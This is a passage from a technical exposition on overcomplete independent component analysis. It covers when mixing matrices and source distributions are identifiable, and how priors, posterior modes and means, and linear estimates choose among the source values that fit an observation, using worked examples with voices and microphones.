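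Condition (ii) restricts the sources instead of the matrix and sets no limit on their number. Taken literally, however, it excludes every source. Adding Gaussian noise of variance one to any source multiplies its characteristic function by exp(−t²/2), so the original function equals the noisy one times exp(t²/2), an exponential factor of degree 2. For degree 2, the condition should exclude only sources with a Gaussian component, meaning those that are the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent variable. This is enough because every a_j a_jᵀ has a positive trace, so any cancellation needs some positive c_j and some negative ones. At least one source therefore has to lose Gaussian variance, which is possible only if it has a Gaussian component.

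Eriksson conjectured, but did not prove, that it would suffice for all sources to have moment generating functions and no Gaussian component. According to a mathematician he consulted, it was not known in 2004 whether two analytic characteristic functions could differ by an exponential factor of degree higher than 2.

### A fourth voice

Add a fourth voice to the running example, with column (1,−1), so that x₁ = s₁ + s₃ + s₄ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃ − s₄. Eriksson and Koivunen use this matrix to show that a model can be identifiable without being unique. The outer products of the last two columns have opposite off-diagonal entries, and their sum is twice the identity:

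a₃a₃ᵀ + a₄a₄ᵀ = 2a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ.

Suppose that each voice occasionally makes a loud click. The click signals are independent, and each is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 or −100 with probability 0.05 each. In the first model, voices 3 and 4 also hum continuously, which adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each. In the second model, voices 1 and 2 hum instead, each with noise of variance 2.

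The clicks affect the recordings in the same way in both models. In the first model, voices 3 and 4 hum, which adds a Gaussian part of variance 2 to each recording. Voice 3's hum makes the two recordings positively correlated and voice 4's makes them negatively correlated, and these effects cancel, so the two Gaussian parts are independent. In the second model, voices 1 and 2 hum, which also adds independent Gaussian parts of variance 2, so x has the same distribution. No source is Gaussian in either model, so the identifiability theorem fixes all four columns of the mixing matrix, but we cannot tell from x which voices hum. For any θ between 0 and 1, we also get the same distribution if the hum has variance 1 − θ in each of voices 3 and 4 and variance 2θ in each of voices 1 and 2.

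With only three voices this exchange is impossible. Suppose that

λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂a₂ᵀ + λ₃a₃a₃ᵀ = 0.

Only a₃a₃ᵀ has non-zero off-diagonal entries, so λ₃ = 0, and the diagonal entries then give λ₁ = λ₂ = 0. The three outer products are therefore linearly independent. Any hum in voice 3 correlates the two recordings, which no hum in voices 1 and 2 can do.

A symmetric p by p matrix has p(p+1)/2 free entries, so at most that many outer products can be linearly independent. Condition (iii) therefore requires

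m ≤ p(p+1)/2,

which allows three sources with two microphones, six with three and 55 with ten. A generic matrix within this limit satisfies the rank condition, but particular matrices may not. If the four-voice example had a third microphone that recorded nothing, the hum could move exactly as before, even though four is less than six. If the third microphone recorded only voice 3, the outer products would be independent.

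In *Generalized Non-Parametric Deconvolution with an Application to Earnings Dynamics*, Bonhomme and Robin (2010) reach the same limit for models with a known A and construct a consistent estimator of the source distributions from empirical characteristic functions. In their simulations, the estimator performs well in finite samples for some distributions and worse for others. Such estimators tend to be sensitive to the choice of smoothing and can produce densities that are negative in places.

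Exceeding the limit doesn't always make the source distributions ambiguous. In the four-voice example, the cubes of the functions a_j·u are linearly independent, so only quadratic terms can cancel. If each of the four voices is exactly silent nine-tenths of the time, none has a Gaussian component that could be removed, so their distributions are unique.

### Known variances

Moving the hum changes the variances of the sources, so an analyst who knew those variances could distinguish the models. Székely and Rao (2000), in *Identifiability of distributions of independent random variables by linear combinations and moments*, calculate how many sources such knowledge allows. If A and the first q moments of every source are known and the characteristic function of x is never zero, the distribution of x determines the source distributions, with trivial exceptions, if and only if m is at most the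 binomial coefficient "p + q choose q + 1". When only the means are known, this limit is again p(p+1)/2. With known means and variances, two microphones are enough for four sources, and with four known moments, four microphones are enough for 56 sources but not for 57.

Eriksson bases condition (v) on this theorem, with q = 2, and concludes that ten mixtures can have up to 220 sources as long as the variances exist. But the clicking and humming voices meet every requirement of condition (v), and their distributions are not unique. The proof assumes that the sources have variance one in both models, since their scale is arbitrary. However, giving voice 3 variance one in each model stretches its column by different amounts, and Székely and Rao's theorem requires the same matrix in both. So condition (v) holds only if the analyst knows the variances relative to the columns, which the usual convention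 of unit-variance sources does not provide. (The printed formula for the rank also multiplies four entries when it should multiply three, the case that gives 220.) If the variances are unknown, condition (iii) guarantees uniqueness for at most 55 sources.

Models can also differ in ways that don't involve Gaussian parts. Eriksson's example has two microphones and six sources, with columns (1,0), (0,1), (1,7), (1,−2), (1,3) and (1,6). It relies on the identity

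2u₁³ − 108u₂³ + (u₁ + 7u₂)³ = (u₁ − 2u₂)³ + (u₁ + 3u₂)³ + (u₁ + 6u₂)³.

There are non-vanishing characteristic functions φ₁ and φ₂ with φ₁(t) = exp(it³)φ₂(t). With suitable scaling, we can replace six sources that have characteristic function φ₁ with six that have φ₂ without changing the distribution of x, because the cubic terms cancel. Knowing the variances would not rule this out, because a cubic term does not affect them.

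Gaussian noise in the microphones leaves A identifiable but makes the sources more ambiguous. In the three-voice example, we cannot tell a hum in voice 1 from noise in the first microphone unless we know how noisy the microphone is. *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA* (Davies, 2004) shows that the noise covariance is only partially identifiable, and argues that this raises questions about certain maximum-likelihood algorithms.

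### Learning a source prior from data

Suppose the analyst of the four-voice recordings observes x = (1,1) and wants to know which voices made the sound. In both models, the probability that nobody clicked is about 99.9%, since clicks could produce this observation only if three of them cancelled. Without clicks, the first model has s₁ = s₂ = 0, and solving the two equations gives s = (0,0,1,0), so voice 3 made the sound alone. The second model has s₃ = s₄ = 0 and gives s = (1,1,0,0), so voices 1 and 2 made it together. Each source prior gives a nearly certain answer, but the two answers share no active voice.

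If nobody clicked, the posterior mean of s at x = (1,1) is (θ, θ, 1 − θ, 0), so models with θ strictly between 0 and 1 give means between those at the two extremes. In these models the values of s are also uncertain, but every model in the family gives x the same distribution.

More recordings would not help to choose between these priors. Both give x the same distribution, so any set of independent observations, including a held-out test set, has the same likelihood under each model. A Bayesian who starts out thinking the two models equally probable will still think so after a million observations, and maximum likelihood favors one only if the analyst has already excluded the other. An analyst who assumes from the start that voices 1 and 2 never hum will get an excellent fit and a confident answer, but the confidence will come from that assumption rather than from the recordings.

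To choose a prior here, the analyst needs information from outside the two recordings, such as the variance of one voice, measured with the scale of its column fixed. That variance would determine θ and therefore how much of the hum belongs to each voice. The three-voice example with non-vanishing characteristic functions needs no such measurement, because with unlimited data only one set of source distributions fits, up to location and scale.

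## Why does one observation not determine the source values?

Even when A and the distribution of every source are known, each observation gives only p equations for the m source values. For x = (1,1) in the running example, the solutions form a line. For any overcomplete A, if s is one solution of A s = x, the others are the vectors s + n with A n = 0. The vectors n form the null space of A, which has dimension m − rank A, so the solution set has that dimension too. With two microphones, the solution set is a line for three voices and an eight-dimensional space for ten.

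### Why no matrix can return every source

A matrix W that recovered every source would have to satisfy W A s = s for every possible value of s, apart from order and scale. The values of independent sources that all vary span m-dimensional space, so W A would have to be the m by m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the rank of W A cannot exceed the rank of A, which is at most p, and p is less than m in an overcomplete model. The separability theorem in Eriksson's thesis therefore excludes overcomplete models. Under this theorem, the model is separable if and only if A has full column rank and at most one source is Gaussian.

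A row of W can still recover source j exactly when column j of the mixing matrix is not a linear combination of the other columns, or equivalently, when every vector in the matrix's null space has a zero in position j. In the running example, each column is a combination of the other two, and the null vector (−1, −1, 1) has no zeros, so no voice can be recovered this way. If we added a third microphone that picked up only a fourth voice, we could recover that voice, but still not the first three.

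Noise makes even a square model overcomplete. Two voices recorded by two microphones, each with its own noise, give four sources and two observations. *Performance Analysis of Source Image Estimators in Blind Source Separation* (2016) describes this case and notes that, in general, no linear transformation separates the voices from the noise. There are exceptions when the noise has few independent parts. For example, two voices and a single noise source recorded by three microphones give three sources and three observations.

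When there are fewer sensors than sources, finding the mixing matrix and extracting the sources are therefore "two different problems", as the tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) puts it.

### How much a linear estimate loses

A matrix can at least give an approximate answer, and the size of its error has a simple formula. Suppose that the sources are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and that A has rank p. Koldovský and Tichavský, in *Methods of Fair Comparison of Performance of Linear ICA Techniques*, give the matrix with the smallest mean squared error when A is known and each microphone has independent noise of variance σ²:

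W = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹.

They use it for a square A, but the formula also holds for an overcomplete one. Without noise the estimate is

ŝ = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹ x = Π s, where Π = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹ A.

The matrix Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of A. The estimate keeps the part of s in that space and loses the part in the null space of A. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one, the expected total squared error is the trace of I − Π, which is m − p.

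In the running example the estimates are

ŝ₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3, ŝ₂ = (2x₂ − x₁)/3 and ŝ₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/3.

Substituting x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃ shows that all three errors have the same size, |s₁ + s₂ − s₃|/3. Each error has a mean square of 1/3, so together they add up to 1, compared with a total source variance of 3. The correlation between each voice and its estimate is √(2/3), or about 0.82. For x = (1,1), the estimate is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), the solution closest to zero. It has all three voices active, although voice 3 alone could have produced the same observation.

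Each voice accounts for a third of the error only because the entries of (−1, −1, 1) all have the same size. If we replace the third column by (2,1), the null vector becomes (−2, −1, 1). The total error is still 1, but voice 1 now accounts for 2/3 of it and the other two voices for 1/6 each.

Any linear estimate loses at least a fraction 1 − p/m of the total variance, which is 80% for ten voices and two microphones. In the running example, adding noise of variance 0.1 to each microphone raises the total error from 1 to about 1.12, so most of the error comes from having too few microphones.

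Even when A is square, its exact inverse is the wrong matrix to use on noisy mixtures, because it can amplify the noise. Koldovský and Tichavský used two standard ICA algorithms, FastICA and JADE, to separate noisy mixtures of two-valued communication signals. Both algorithms estimated their separating matrices from the data, yet they produced fewer bit errors than the inverse of the true mixing matrix.

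If the sources are Gaussian, the best linear function of x has the smallest mean squared error of any function of x. For other sources, a nonlinear function can do better, and for some it can recover the sources exactly.

### Nonlinear functions of continuous sources

It cannot be exact if every source has a probability density. In the running example, write t for the value of s₃ and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the densities of the three voices. Once we have observed x, the density of t is proportional to

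f₁(x₁ − t) f₂(x₂ − t) f₃(t).

A variable with a density equals any particular number with probability zero, so a source vector computed as a function of x is exactly right with probability zero. The same argument works for any overcomplete A, with a density over m − rank A dimensions instead of one.

For example, suppose each voice has a loudness uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. These sources are bounded and non-Gaussian, so the distribution of x determines both A and the source distributions, up to the usual ambiguities. Even an analyst who knows A and the source distributions exactly cannot recover the sources from x = (0.2, 1.1). Voice 3 cannot be louder than 0.2, since voice 1 would then be negative, and it cannot be quieter than 0.1, since voice 2 would then exceed 1. Every value in between is equally likely, so the analyst can only narrow each voice's loudness to an interval of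 width 0.1. At x = (1, 1), voice 3 can have any loudness from 0 to 1.

Taleb and Jutten (1999) state in *On underdetermined source separation* that, in general, the sources can be restored up to an arbitrary additive random vector. Here that vector is a random multiple of (−1, −1, 1).

### The exact condition for recovery

When A is known and there is no noise, some function of x recovers s with probability one if and only if A is one-to-one on a set of source vectors that has probability one.

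The condition is sufficient because, if S is the set it describes, any x that comes from a vector in S has only one solution of A s = x in S, and the function can return that solution. The condition is also necessary. Suppose a function g recovers s with probability one, and let S now be the set of all s with g(A s) = s. This set has probability one. If two vectors s and s′ in S gave the same x, then g(x) would equal both, so s = s′.

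The condition depends on the possible values of the sources as well as on A. Sources with densities do not meet it because a set on which A is one-to-one contains at most one point of each solution set, and such a set has zero volume. Sources limited to fewer values may meet it, even if not all of them are discrete. Suppose voices 1 and 2 in the running example are uniformly distributed between 0 and ½, while voice 3 is either 0 or 1. Then x₁ is at most ½ if voice 3 is off and at least 1 if it is on. We can therefore determine s₃ from x₁ and subtract it from both recordings to get the other two voices. Sparse sources are restricted in a different way, which has its own conditions on A.

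### Sources that are either on or off

If each of the three voices can only be 0 or 1, there are eight possible source vectors. We can list the observation each one produces, first with the matrix we have been using and then with its third column replaced by (2,1).

| s | x with third column (1,1) | x with third column (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
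| (1,1,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| (0,0,1) | (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0,1) | (2,1) | (3,1) |
| (0,1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) |
| (1,1,1) | (2,2) | (3,2) |

With the matrix from the running example, the source vectors (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) both give x = (1,1), and every other observation comes from only one source vector. If all eight source vectors are equally likely, the analyst recovers s with certainty three-quarters of the time and otherwise has to guess between two vectors. A prior that makes one of the two more probable improves the guess but cannot make it certain.

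With the column (2,1) all eight observations are different, so a lookup table recovers every source vector. A formula can do it too. Voice 3 is off when x₁ is 0 or 1 and on when x₁ is 2 or 3, which gives

s₃ = x₁(x₁ − 1)(7 − 2x₁)/6, s₁ = x₁ − 2s₃ and s₂ = x₂ − s₃.

A linear estimate cannot recover the voices exactly, as the cubic formula does. If the voices are fair coin flips, each with variance ¼, even the best linear estimate has a total squared error of ¼ after correcting for the means. *Blind Source Separation* describes an algorithm for digital signals based on a similar idea. The algorithm writes the restriction to a few values as polynomial equations (s² = s for a 0/1 source) and combines them with powers of the observations. It then treats products of sources as extra unknowns in a linear system.

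Two distinct source vectors produce the same observation, or collide, when A maps their difference d to zero. For 0/1 sources, the entries of d are −1, 0 or 1. If the first two columns of A are (1,0) and (0,1) and the third is (a,b), a collision occurs exactly when a and b both belong to {−1, 0, 1}. A slight change to the running matrix can therefore remove the collision. Sources that take finitely many values have finitely many differences d, and the matrices satisfying A d = 0 for any given nonzero d have probability zero. So a generic A allows exact recovery of such sources, regardless of their number.

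The running matrix shows that discrete sources cannot always be recovered, so two general statements in the literature are too strong. Taleb and Jutten say that the additive vector is "certain" for discrete sources, and *Blind Source Separation* says that inversion is possible when the sources take values from a finite set. Wang and Seigal make the opposite claim in a remark, saying that once the sources outnumber the observations, we can no longer recover the sources but may still recover the mixing matrix. This is correct for linear recovery and for sources with densities. But one of the applications in the same remark is image decomposition, where the columns of A are image components and the sources are Bernoulli (0/1) variables. Those sources can be recovered from noiseless data when A is generic and known exactly.

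Even one microphone can be enough to recover the sources. If x = s₁ + 2s₂ + 4s₃ and each source is 0 or 1, the sources are the binary digits of x. The theorem about non-Gaussian sources does not guarantee that the weights can be found here, because with a single microphone all columns of the mixing matrix are collinear. *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (Behr and Munk, 2015) studies when both the weights and the sources can be found from such a recording, given the list of values that the sources can take. Its simplest example has two 0/1 sources with positive weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1. The possible observations are 0, a₁, a₂ and 1, which are all different if a₁ ≠ a₂. The analyst must also observe one source active without the other at least once. If both sources always had the same value, x would only ever be 0 or 1, whatever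 the weights.

The alphabet separation boundary, as Behr and Munk call it, is the smallest distance between the observations from two different source vectors. It has to be positive for every source vector to be recoverable, and the larger it is, the more noise recovery can tolerate. With the column (2,1), the eight observations are at least 1 apart, so the source vector can still be recovered if noise moves x by less than ½. Ten 0/1 sources with positive weights that add up to 1 give 1,024 observations between 0 and 1, and two of these must lie within 1/1,023 of each other. In theory, ten such sources can be recovered from a single microphone, but in practice a little noise would prevent it.

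### Why more observations may not help

An estimate of A combines many observations, so it improves as their number grows. For example, *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) computes covariance matrices for many choices of a vector u, weighting each observation x by exp(u·x). With enough data, each matrix is close to a combination of the products a_j a_jᵀ, and an optimisation step then searches for the individual columns a_j. The paper leaves estimating the source values for future research.

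Eriksson assumes in his thesis that the sources are independent over time. Under that assumption, an analyst who already knows A and the source distributions can learn nothing more about s at one moment from observations at other moments.

If the sources depend on their own past, observations at other moments can help determine their values at a given moment. Suppose each 0/1 voice in the running example starts on or off with equal probability and then keeps its state at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The first observation is (1,1), which could come from (1,1,0) or (0,0,1). The second is (1,2), which can only come from (0,1,1). Reaching that state takes one switch from (0,0,1) but two from (1,1,0), so the odds are 99 to 1 that voice 3 was speaking alone at the first moment. If the second observation had been (1,1) again, the odds would have stayed even.

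Dependence over time can also make recovery exact. Observations at T time points together give pT equations in mT unknown source values. If the sources are independent over time, these equations are T separate copies of the original problem. If they are dependent, the possible sequences of source values may form a much smaller set, on which the map from sources to observations is one-to-one.

Suppose each of the three voices is a pure tone with a different known frequency and a random loudness and phase. Two numbers then describe each voice, so there are six unknowns however long the recording lasts. If two sets of voices gave the same recordings, the difference between them in voice 3 would be the negative of the difference in voice 1 and of the difference in voice 2. Each difference is a tone at that voice's frequency, and two tones of different frequencies, both below half the sampling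 rate, cannot have equal values at four consecutive moments unless both are silent. Four observations from each microphone therefore determine all three voices, even though the loudness and phase have continuous distributions and no single observation would be enough.

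## How does a source prior choose among the possible values?

When the sources have densities and each moment is independent of the others, no function of x returns their true values. With a source prior, an analyst who knows A can still say which vectors in the solution set are more probable than others. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

p(s | x, A) ∝ p(x | A, s) p(s).

Without noise, the first factor is zero unless A s = x. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the solution set and rescaled to total probability one. In the running example, this gives the density of t = s₃ from the previous section. At x = (1,1), that density is proportional to f₁(1 − t) f₂(1 − t) f₃(t).

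If each microphone adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², source vectors near the solution set are possible too, and

−log p(s | x, A) = |x − A s|²/(2σ²) − log f₁(s₁) − … − log f_m(s_m) + constant.

The first term penalises a poor fit to the recordings, and the others penalise improbable source values. As σ² goes to zero, the posterior approaches the noiseless one.

The sources are independent under the prior but not under the posterior. At x = (1,1), voices 1 and 2 must be equally loud, and the more voice 3 contributes to the sound, the less they contribute. In *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003) attribute this dependence to "explaining away" and note that it generally makes the posterior intractable. Here, though, only one number, t, is free, so we can do the calculations by hand.

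### Three answers for one observation

If every source has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one, the posterior density of t is proportional to exp(−½[2(1 − t)² + t²]), which is a Gaussian with mean ⅔ and variance ⅓. Its mean and its mode (the point of highest density) both give s = (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which is also the best linear estimate from the previous section.

A Laplace prior with rate one gives each source the density ½ exp(−|s|), which has a sharp corner at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The posterior mode is then the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, so we minimise 2|1 − t| + |t|. This sum falls steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, then rises. The mode is therefore (0,0,1), where only voice 3 is speaking.

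For any x, the sum |x₁ − t| + |x₂ − t| + |t| is smallest when t is the median of 0, x₁ and x₂, which makes at least one voice exactly zero. Likewise, in larger models, if more than p sources are active, their columns are linearly dependent, so we can change those sources without changing x. One direction of change does not increase the sum, and following it eventually brings some source to zero. Some minimiser therefore has at most p active sources. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, find such a minimiser by linear programming.

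The zeros in the estimate are not evidence that any voice was silent, because under the Laplace prior all three voices are active with probability one. Heavy tails alone would not produce these zeros. The Cauchy distribution has heavier tails than the Laplace but no corner at zero, and with standard Cauchy priors the mode at x = (1,1) is about (0.26, 0.26, 0.74).

The posterior mean gives a third estimate. With the Laplace prior, the density of t is proportional to exp(−2|1 − t| − |t|). Integrating it puts about 11% of the probability below t = 0, 58% between 0 and 1, and 31% above 1. The mean of t is about 0.71, which gives s ≈ (0.29, 0.29, 0.71). This estimate has no zeros and is much closer to the Gaussian answer than to the Laplace mode.

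If the voices really are Laplace with rate one, each has variance 2, and we can compare the total squared errors of the three estimates:

| Estimate | s at x = (1,1) | Expected error at x = (1,1) | Average error over all x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Laplace prior, mode | (0, 0, 1) | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| Laplace prior, mean | (0.29, 0.29, 0.71) | 1.03 | 1.74 |

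The Gaussian estimate misses each voice by the average of s₁, s₂ and −s₃, apart from sign, while the Laplace mode misses each by the median of the same three numbers. The median of three Laplace variables varies only slightly less than their average, so the averages in the first two rows are close. The posterior mean is best because it minimises the expected squared error by definition, but it still loses 29% of the total source variance.

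At x = (1,1), the Laplace mode is worse than the linear estimate, even though the mode uses the correct prior and the linear estimate does not. The mode does better than the linear estimate for larger observations. At x = (10,10), its expected error is about 4.7, compared with 24.7 for the linear estimate and 3.3 for the posterior mean. The posterior mean there is about (0.67, 0.67, 9.33).

Weak noise changes these answers only slightly. With noise variance 0.1 in each microphone, the Gaussian answer at x = (1,1) becomes about (0.32, 0.32, 0.65) and the Laplace mode becomes (0, 0, 0.95). If the noise variance is 2 or more, the Laplace mode is zero for all three voices, which means the whole observation is treated as noise.

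### Voices that are either on or off

With 0/1 sources, x = (1,1) has only two explanations, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). If each voice is on with probability q, their prior probabilities are q²(1 − q) and q(1 − q)². The odds of (1,1,0) against (0,0,1) are therefore

q²(1 − q) : q(1 − q)² = q/(1 − q).

With q = 0.1, voice 3 speaking alone is nine times as probable as voices 1 and 2 speaking together. Out of 1,000 moments, about 90 give x = (1,1). Voice 3 speaks alone in about 81 of them, and voices 1 and 2 speak together in the other 9. An analyst who always reports the mode, voice 3 alone, is right in about 90% of these moments but cannot tell which 9 answers are wrong.

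The posterior mean is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The sources never take these values, but each entry is the probability that the corresponding voice is on. The mode is the right summary for naming the speakers because it has the smallest chance of naming the wrong set. The mean is more useful for judging how far to trust that answer.

When q is above ½, the preference reverses and the explanation with more voices wins. It can also reverse when every voice is rarely on. If voices 1 and 2 are on with probability 0.1 but voice 3 with probability 0.01, the odds are

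(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99) : (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.2 to 1,

in favor of the two voices. The most probable explanation is not always the one with the fewest active sources.

### The scale of a column

Rescaling a column of the mixing matrix does not affect identifiability, but it can change the estimated sources. Suppose the third column of the running matrix is (0.4, 0.4) instead of (1,1). Source 3 must then equal 2.5 to produce x = (1,1) alone. Under a Laplace prior with rate one for every source, the mode is the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 2.5 for source 3 alone and 2 for (1,1,0), so the mode is now (1,1,0), in which voices 1 and 2 speak together.

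The answer switches when the third column is (½, ½). Every way of sharing the sound between voice 3 and the other two then has the same prior density, so the posterior density is constant along a segment of the solution set. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) mentions such ridges as pathological cases. The Gaussian answer also changes, but gradually, with the part of each recording attributed to voice 3 falling from 0.67 to 0.24 as the column shrinks from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.4).

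The contradiction disappears if the analyst rescales the prior with the column. Shrinking the column by a factor of 0.4 makes the source values 2.5 times as large, so the rate of their Laplace distribution has to fall from 1 to 0.4. The penalty for the value 2.5 is then 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and the solution with voice 3 alone again has the lowest total penalty.

The prior favors values according to how loud each voice typically is at the microphones, which depends on both the column and the source distribution. In a unique model, the data determine this up to a constant shift, so an analyst who learns each source's distribution along with its column has no arbitrary choice to make. Problems arise when an analyst fixes the columns by one convention and takes the prior from another.

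For example, Podosinnikova and colleagues scale every column of A to unit length, which does no harm because they estimate only A. They suggest dictionary-learning methods for finding the source values afterwards. But applying the same penalty to every source at that stage would assume that all the voices are equally loud when the columns have unit length, and nothing in the estimate of A supports this.

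Koldovský and Tichavský note that, in the square case, the scales matter for reconstructing the sources only when there is noise. In the overcomplete case, the scales matter even without noise, because the prior determines which point in the solution set is selected.

### Learning the mixing matrix with a prior

So far A has been known. Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, learn A as well, by treating it as the parameter of a probabilistic model of the data. They present this as a generalisation of ICA that can separate more sources than mixtures. The method looks for the A with the highest likelihood, where the likelihood of one observation is

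p(x | A) = ∫ p(x | A, s) p(s) ds.

The likelihood p(x | A) is an integral over every source vector that could have produced x, weighted by the prior. Changing the prior therefore changes the likelihood and can change which A fits best. For example, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, x is Gaussian for every A, so the likelihood depends on the recordings only through their covariance.

Lewicki and Olshausen show that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to A is proportional to the posterior average of (x − A s)sᵀ. Each learning step therefore requires inferring the sources for every observation it uses. Methods based on cumulants or characteristic functions can estimate A without inferring the sources.

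The integral usually has no closed form, so Lewicki and his coauthors approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its mode ŝ. This gives

log p(x | A) ≈ log p(ŝ) − |x − A ŝ|²/(2σ²) − ½ log det H + constant,

where H = AᵀA/σ² − ∇²log p(ŝ) measures how sharply the posterior is peaked. A wide peak, where det H is small, adds to the likelihood because many source vectors then explain x almost equally well. The corner of the Laplace density has no second derivative, so they round it off with a hyperbolic tangent.

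A Gaussian centred on the mode can be a poor match for the posterior. At x = (1,1) in the running example, 69% of the posterior under the Laplace prior lies on one side of the mode.

The directions of the columns of A can be learned correctly even when the prior is wrong. In the conference paper, Lewicki and Sejnowski mixed three and then four sources into two channels. They drew the source values from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, but inferred them under a Laplace prior. The algorithm took 30 steps with 200 observations each, and in every case the learned directions matched the true ones. The lengths of the columns were less precise, possibly because of the approximation. Lewicki and Sejnowski add that the sources can be separated only to a limited extent.

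### What the mode leaves out

An earlier sparse-coding algorithm by Olshausen and Field keeps only the mode and ignores the volume around it. A single source shows the first problem. Let x = a s, where s is Laplace with rate one. The likelihood is exp(−|x|/|a|)/(2|a|), and its average logarithm is highest when |a| equals the average of |x|. If we replace the integral over s by its largest value, the factor 1/|a| disappears. The criterion then improves without limit as |a| grows, because larger columns allow smaller sources.

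Here the columns of the mixing matrix grow and the sources collapse. Olshausen and Field prevent this by rescaling the columns in a separate step until the sources have the variance that the prior requires. By contrast, Teh and colleagues say that an extra condition is needed to stop the mixing matrix from collapsing to zero.

Fixing the column lengths does not correct their directions. Suppose we remove voice 2 from the running example and give the remaining columns unit length, so that they point along (1,0) and (1,1), 45° apart. Both sources are Laplace with rate one. With the true matrix, the sum of the sources' absolute values averages 2. If we turn each column 9° away from the other, so that they are 63° apart, the average falls to about 1.87. Minimising this sum therefore gives the wrong matrix, even with unlimited data and the correct prior.

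The full likelihood favors the true columns because it also divides by |det A|, which here is the sine of the angle between the columns. With this factor, the average negative log-likelihood is 1.65 for the true columns and 1.76 for the wrong ones, apart from a shared constant. Podosinnikova and colleagues describe maximum likelihood with a Laplace prior as equivalent to sparse coding with a penalty on absolute values, but this example shows that the two methods can favor different choices of A. They coincide only if the likelihood's integral over the sources is replaced by the largest value of its integrand.

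This bias depends on the voices never being exactly silent. If each voice were silent more than about 71% of the time, small turns of this kind would raise the average instead. Exact zeros also change what we can recover from a single observation, as the next section explains.

Other methods keep more of the posterior. Teh and colleagues list variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to it, and Markov chain sampling. For its mixtures of three sources in two channels, *Blind Audio Source Separation* uses Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given all the others. Sampling one source value at a time would fail without noise. In the running example, any two voices and the recordings determine the third, so no single voice could change. With very little noise, each voice could change only in tiny steps.

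### Features computed directly from x

Teh and colleagues avoid the inference problem by changing the model. They define m features as functions of the observation, u = W x, where W has m rows and p columns. Each feature u_j contributes an energy E_j(u_j), and the probability density of x is

p(x) = exp(−E₁(u₁) − … − E_m(u_m))/Z,

where Z makes the total probability one. When m = p, this is ordinary noiseless ICA, with W as the inverse of A and each energy as the negative logarithm of a source density. When m is larger than p, it is a different model. Computing the features still takes one matrix multiplication, and the answer is unique for every x.

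If W has rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the features are x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. At x = (1,1) they are (1, 1, 2). The third feature is always the sum of the other two, so the features can never equal a vector such as (0,0,1), in which only voice 3 is active. They describe the observation but do not identify which voices produced it.

The drawback is that the features are no longer independent before we see x. Teh and colleagues explain this with an imaginary, very inefficient way of sampling from the model, in which we draw all the features independently and reject every draw that no x could have produced. In our example, we would keep only draws with u₃ = u₁ + u₂. With energies |u_j|, the first two features have opposite signs two-thirds of the time, because opposite signs keep the third feature small. Independent features with the same symmetric densities would have opposite signs half the time.

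In an overcomplete energy-based model, the computational difficulty is in learning rather than inference. The normalising constant Z generally has no formula, and drawing samples of x requires a Markov chain. In the model x = A s, by contrast, sampling x is easy and inferring s is hard. Teh and colleagues train their model by contrastive divergence. They run a Markov chain for a few steps from each data point, then lower the energy of the data and raise the energy of the points the chain reached. They learned 768 features from image patches of 256 pixels this way, and most of the features resembled localised stripes of one orientation.

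The features need not be independent causes if the aim is to describe images or to model the density of x. For separating voices, Teh and colleagues consider the model with independent sources clearly more appropriate. Inference is easy in their own model, but they say the model cannot recover more sound sources than there are sensors.

### If the prior is wrong

A posterior probability of 90% means that the explanation is correct in 90% of such cases, if the model and the prior are right. Suppose the analyst of the 0/1 voices assumes q = 0.1, but each voice is actually on half the time. At x = (1,1) the analyst reports voice 3 alone with 90% confidence and is right only half the time. More recordings would reveal the error, because all three voices would be silent in 73% of moments if q were 0.1, but they are actually silent in only 12.5%.

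Observations of x would not expose every error in the source prior. With q = 0.1, x = (1,1) occurs in 9% of moments. Suppose that voices 1 and 2 together always produce this observation and voice 3 never speaks alone, while every other source vector keeps its old probability. The distribution of x is unchanged, but the answer "voice 3 alone, with 90% probability" is now wrong every time.

Only the assumption of independence rules this out, because the two explanations produce the same x and the recordings cannot distinguish them. If the voices are independent, the other observations determine how often each voice speaks, and therefore how the 9% divides between the two explanations. Independence thus matters both for finding A and for justifying the posterior. Even with independent sources, however, the recordings may not determine the prior, as the humming voices showed.

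Success at coding or denoising also does not show that a prior chooses the source vector that produced the sound. For short segments of speech, Lewicki and Sejnowski report that coding takes 2.19 bits per sample with a learned set of 128 columns, compared with 3.86 bits for a Fourier set of the same size. This is good evidence that the learned model describes the distribution of speech better. Denoising needs only a good estimate of A s, which is the same for every vector in a solution set.

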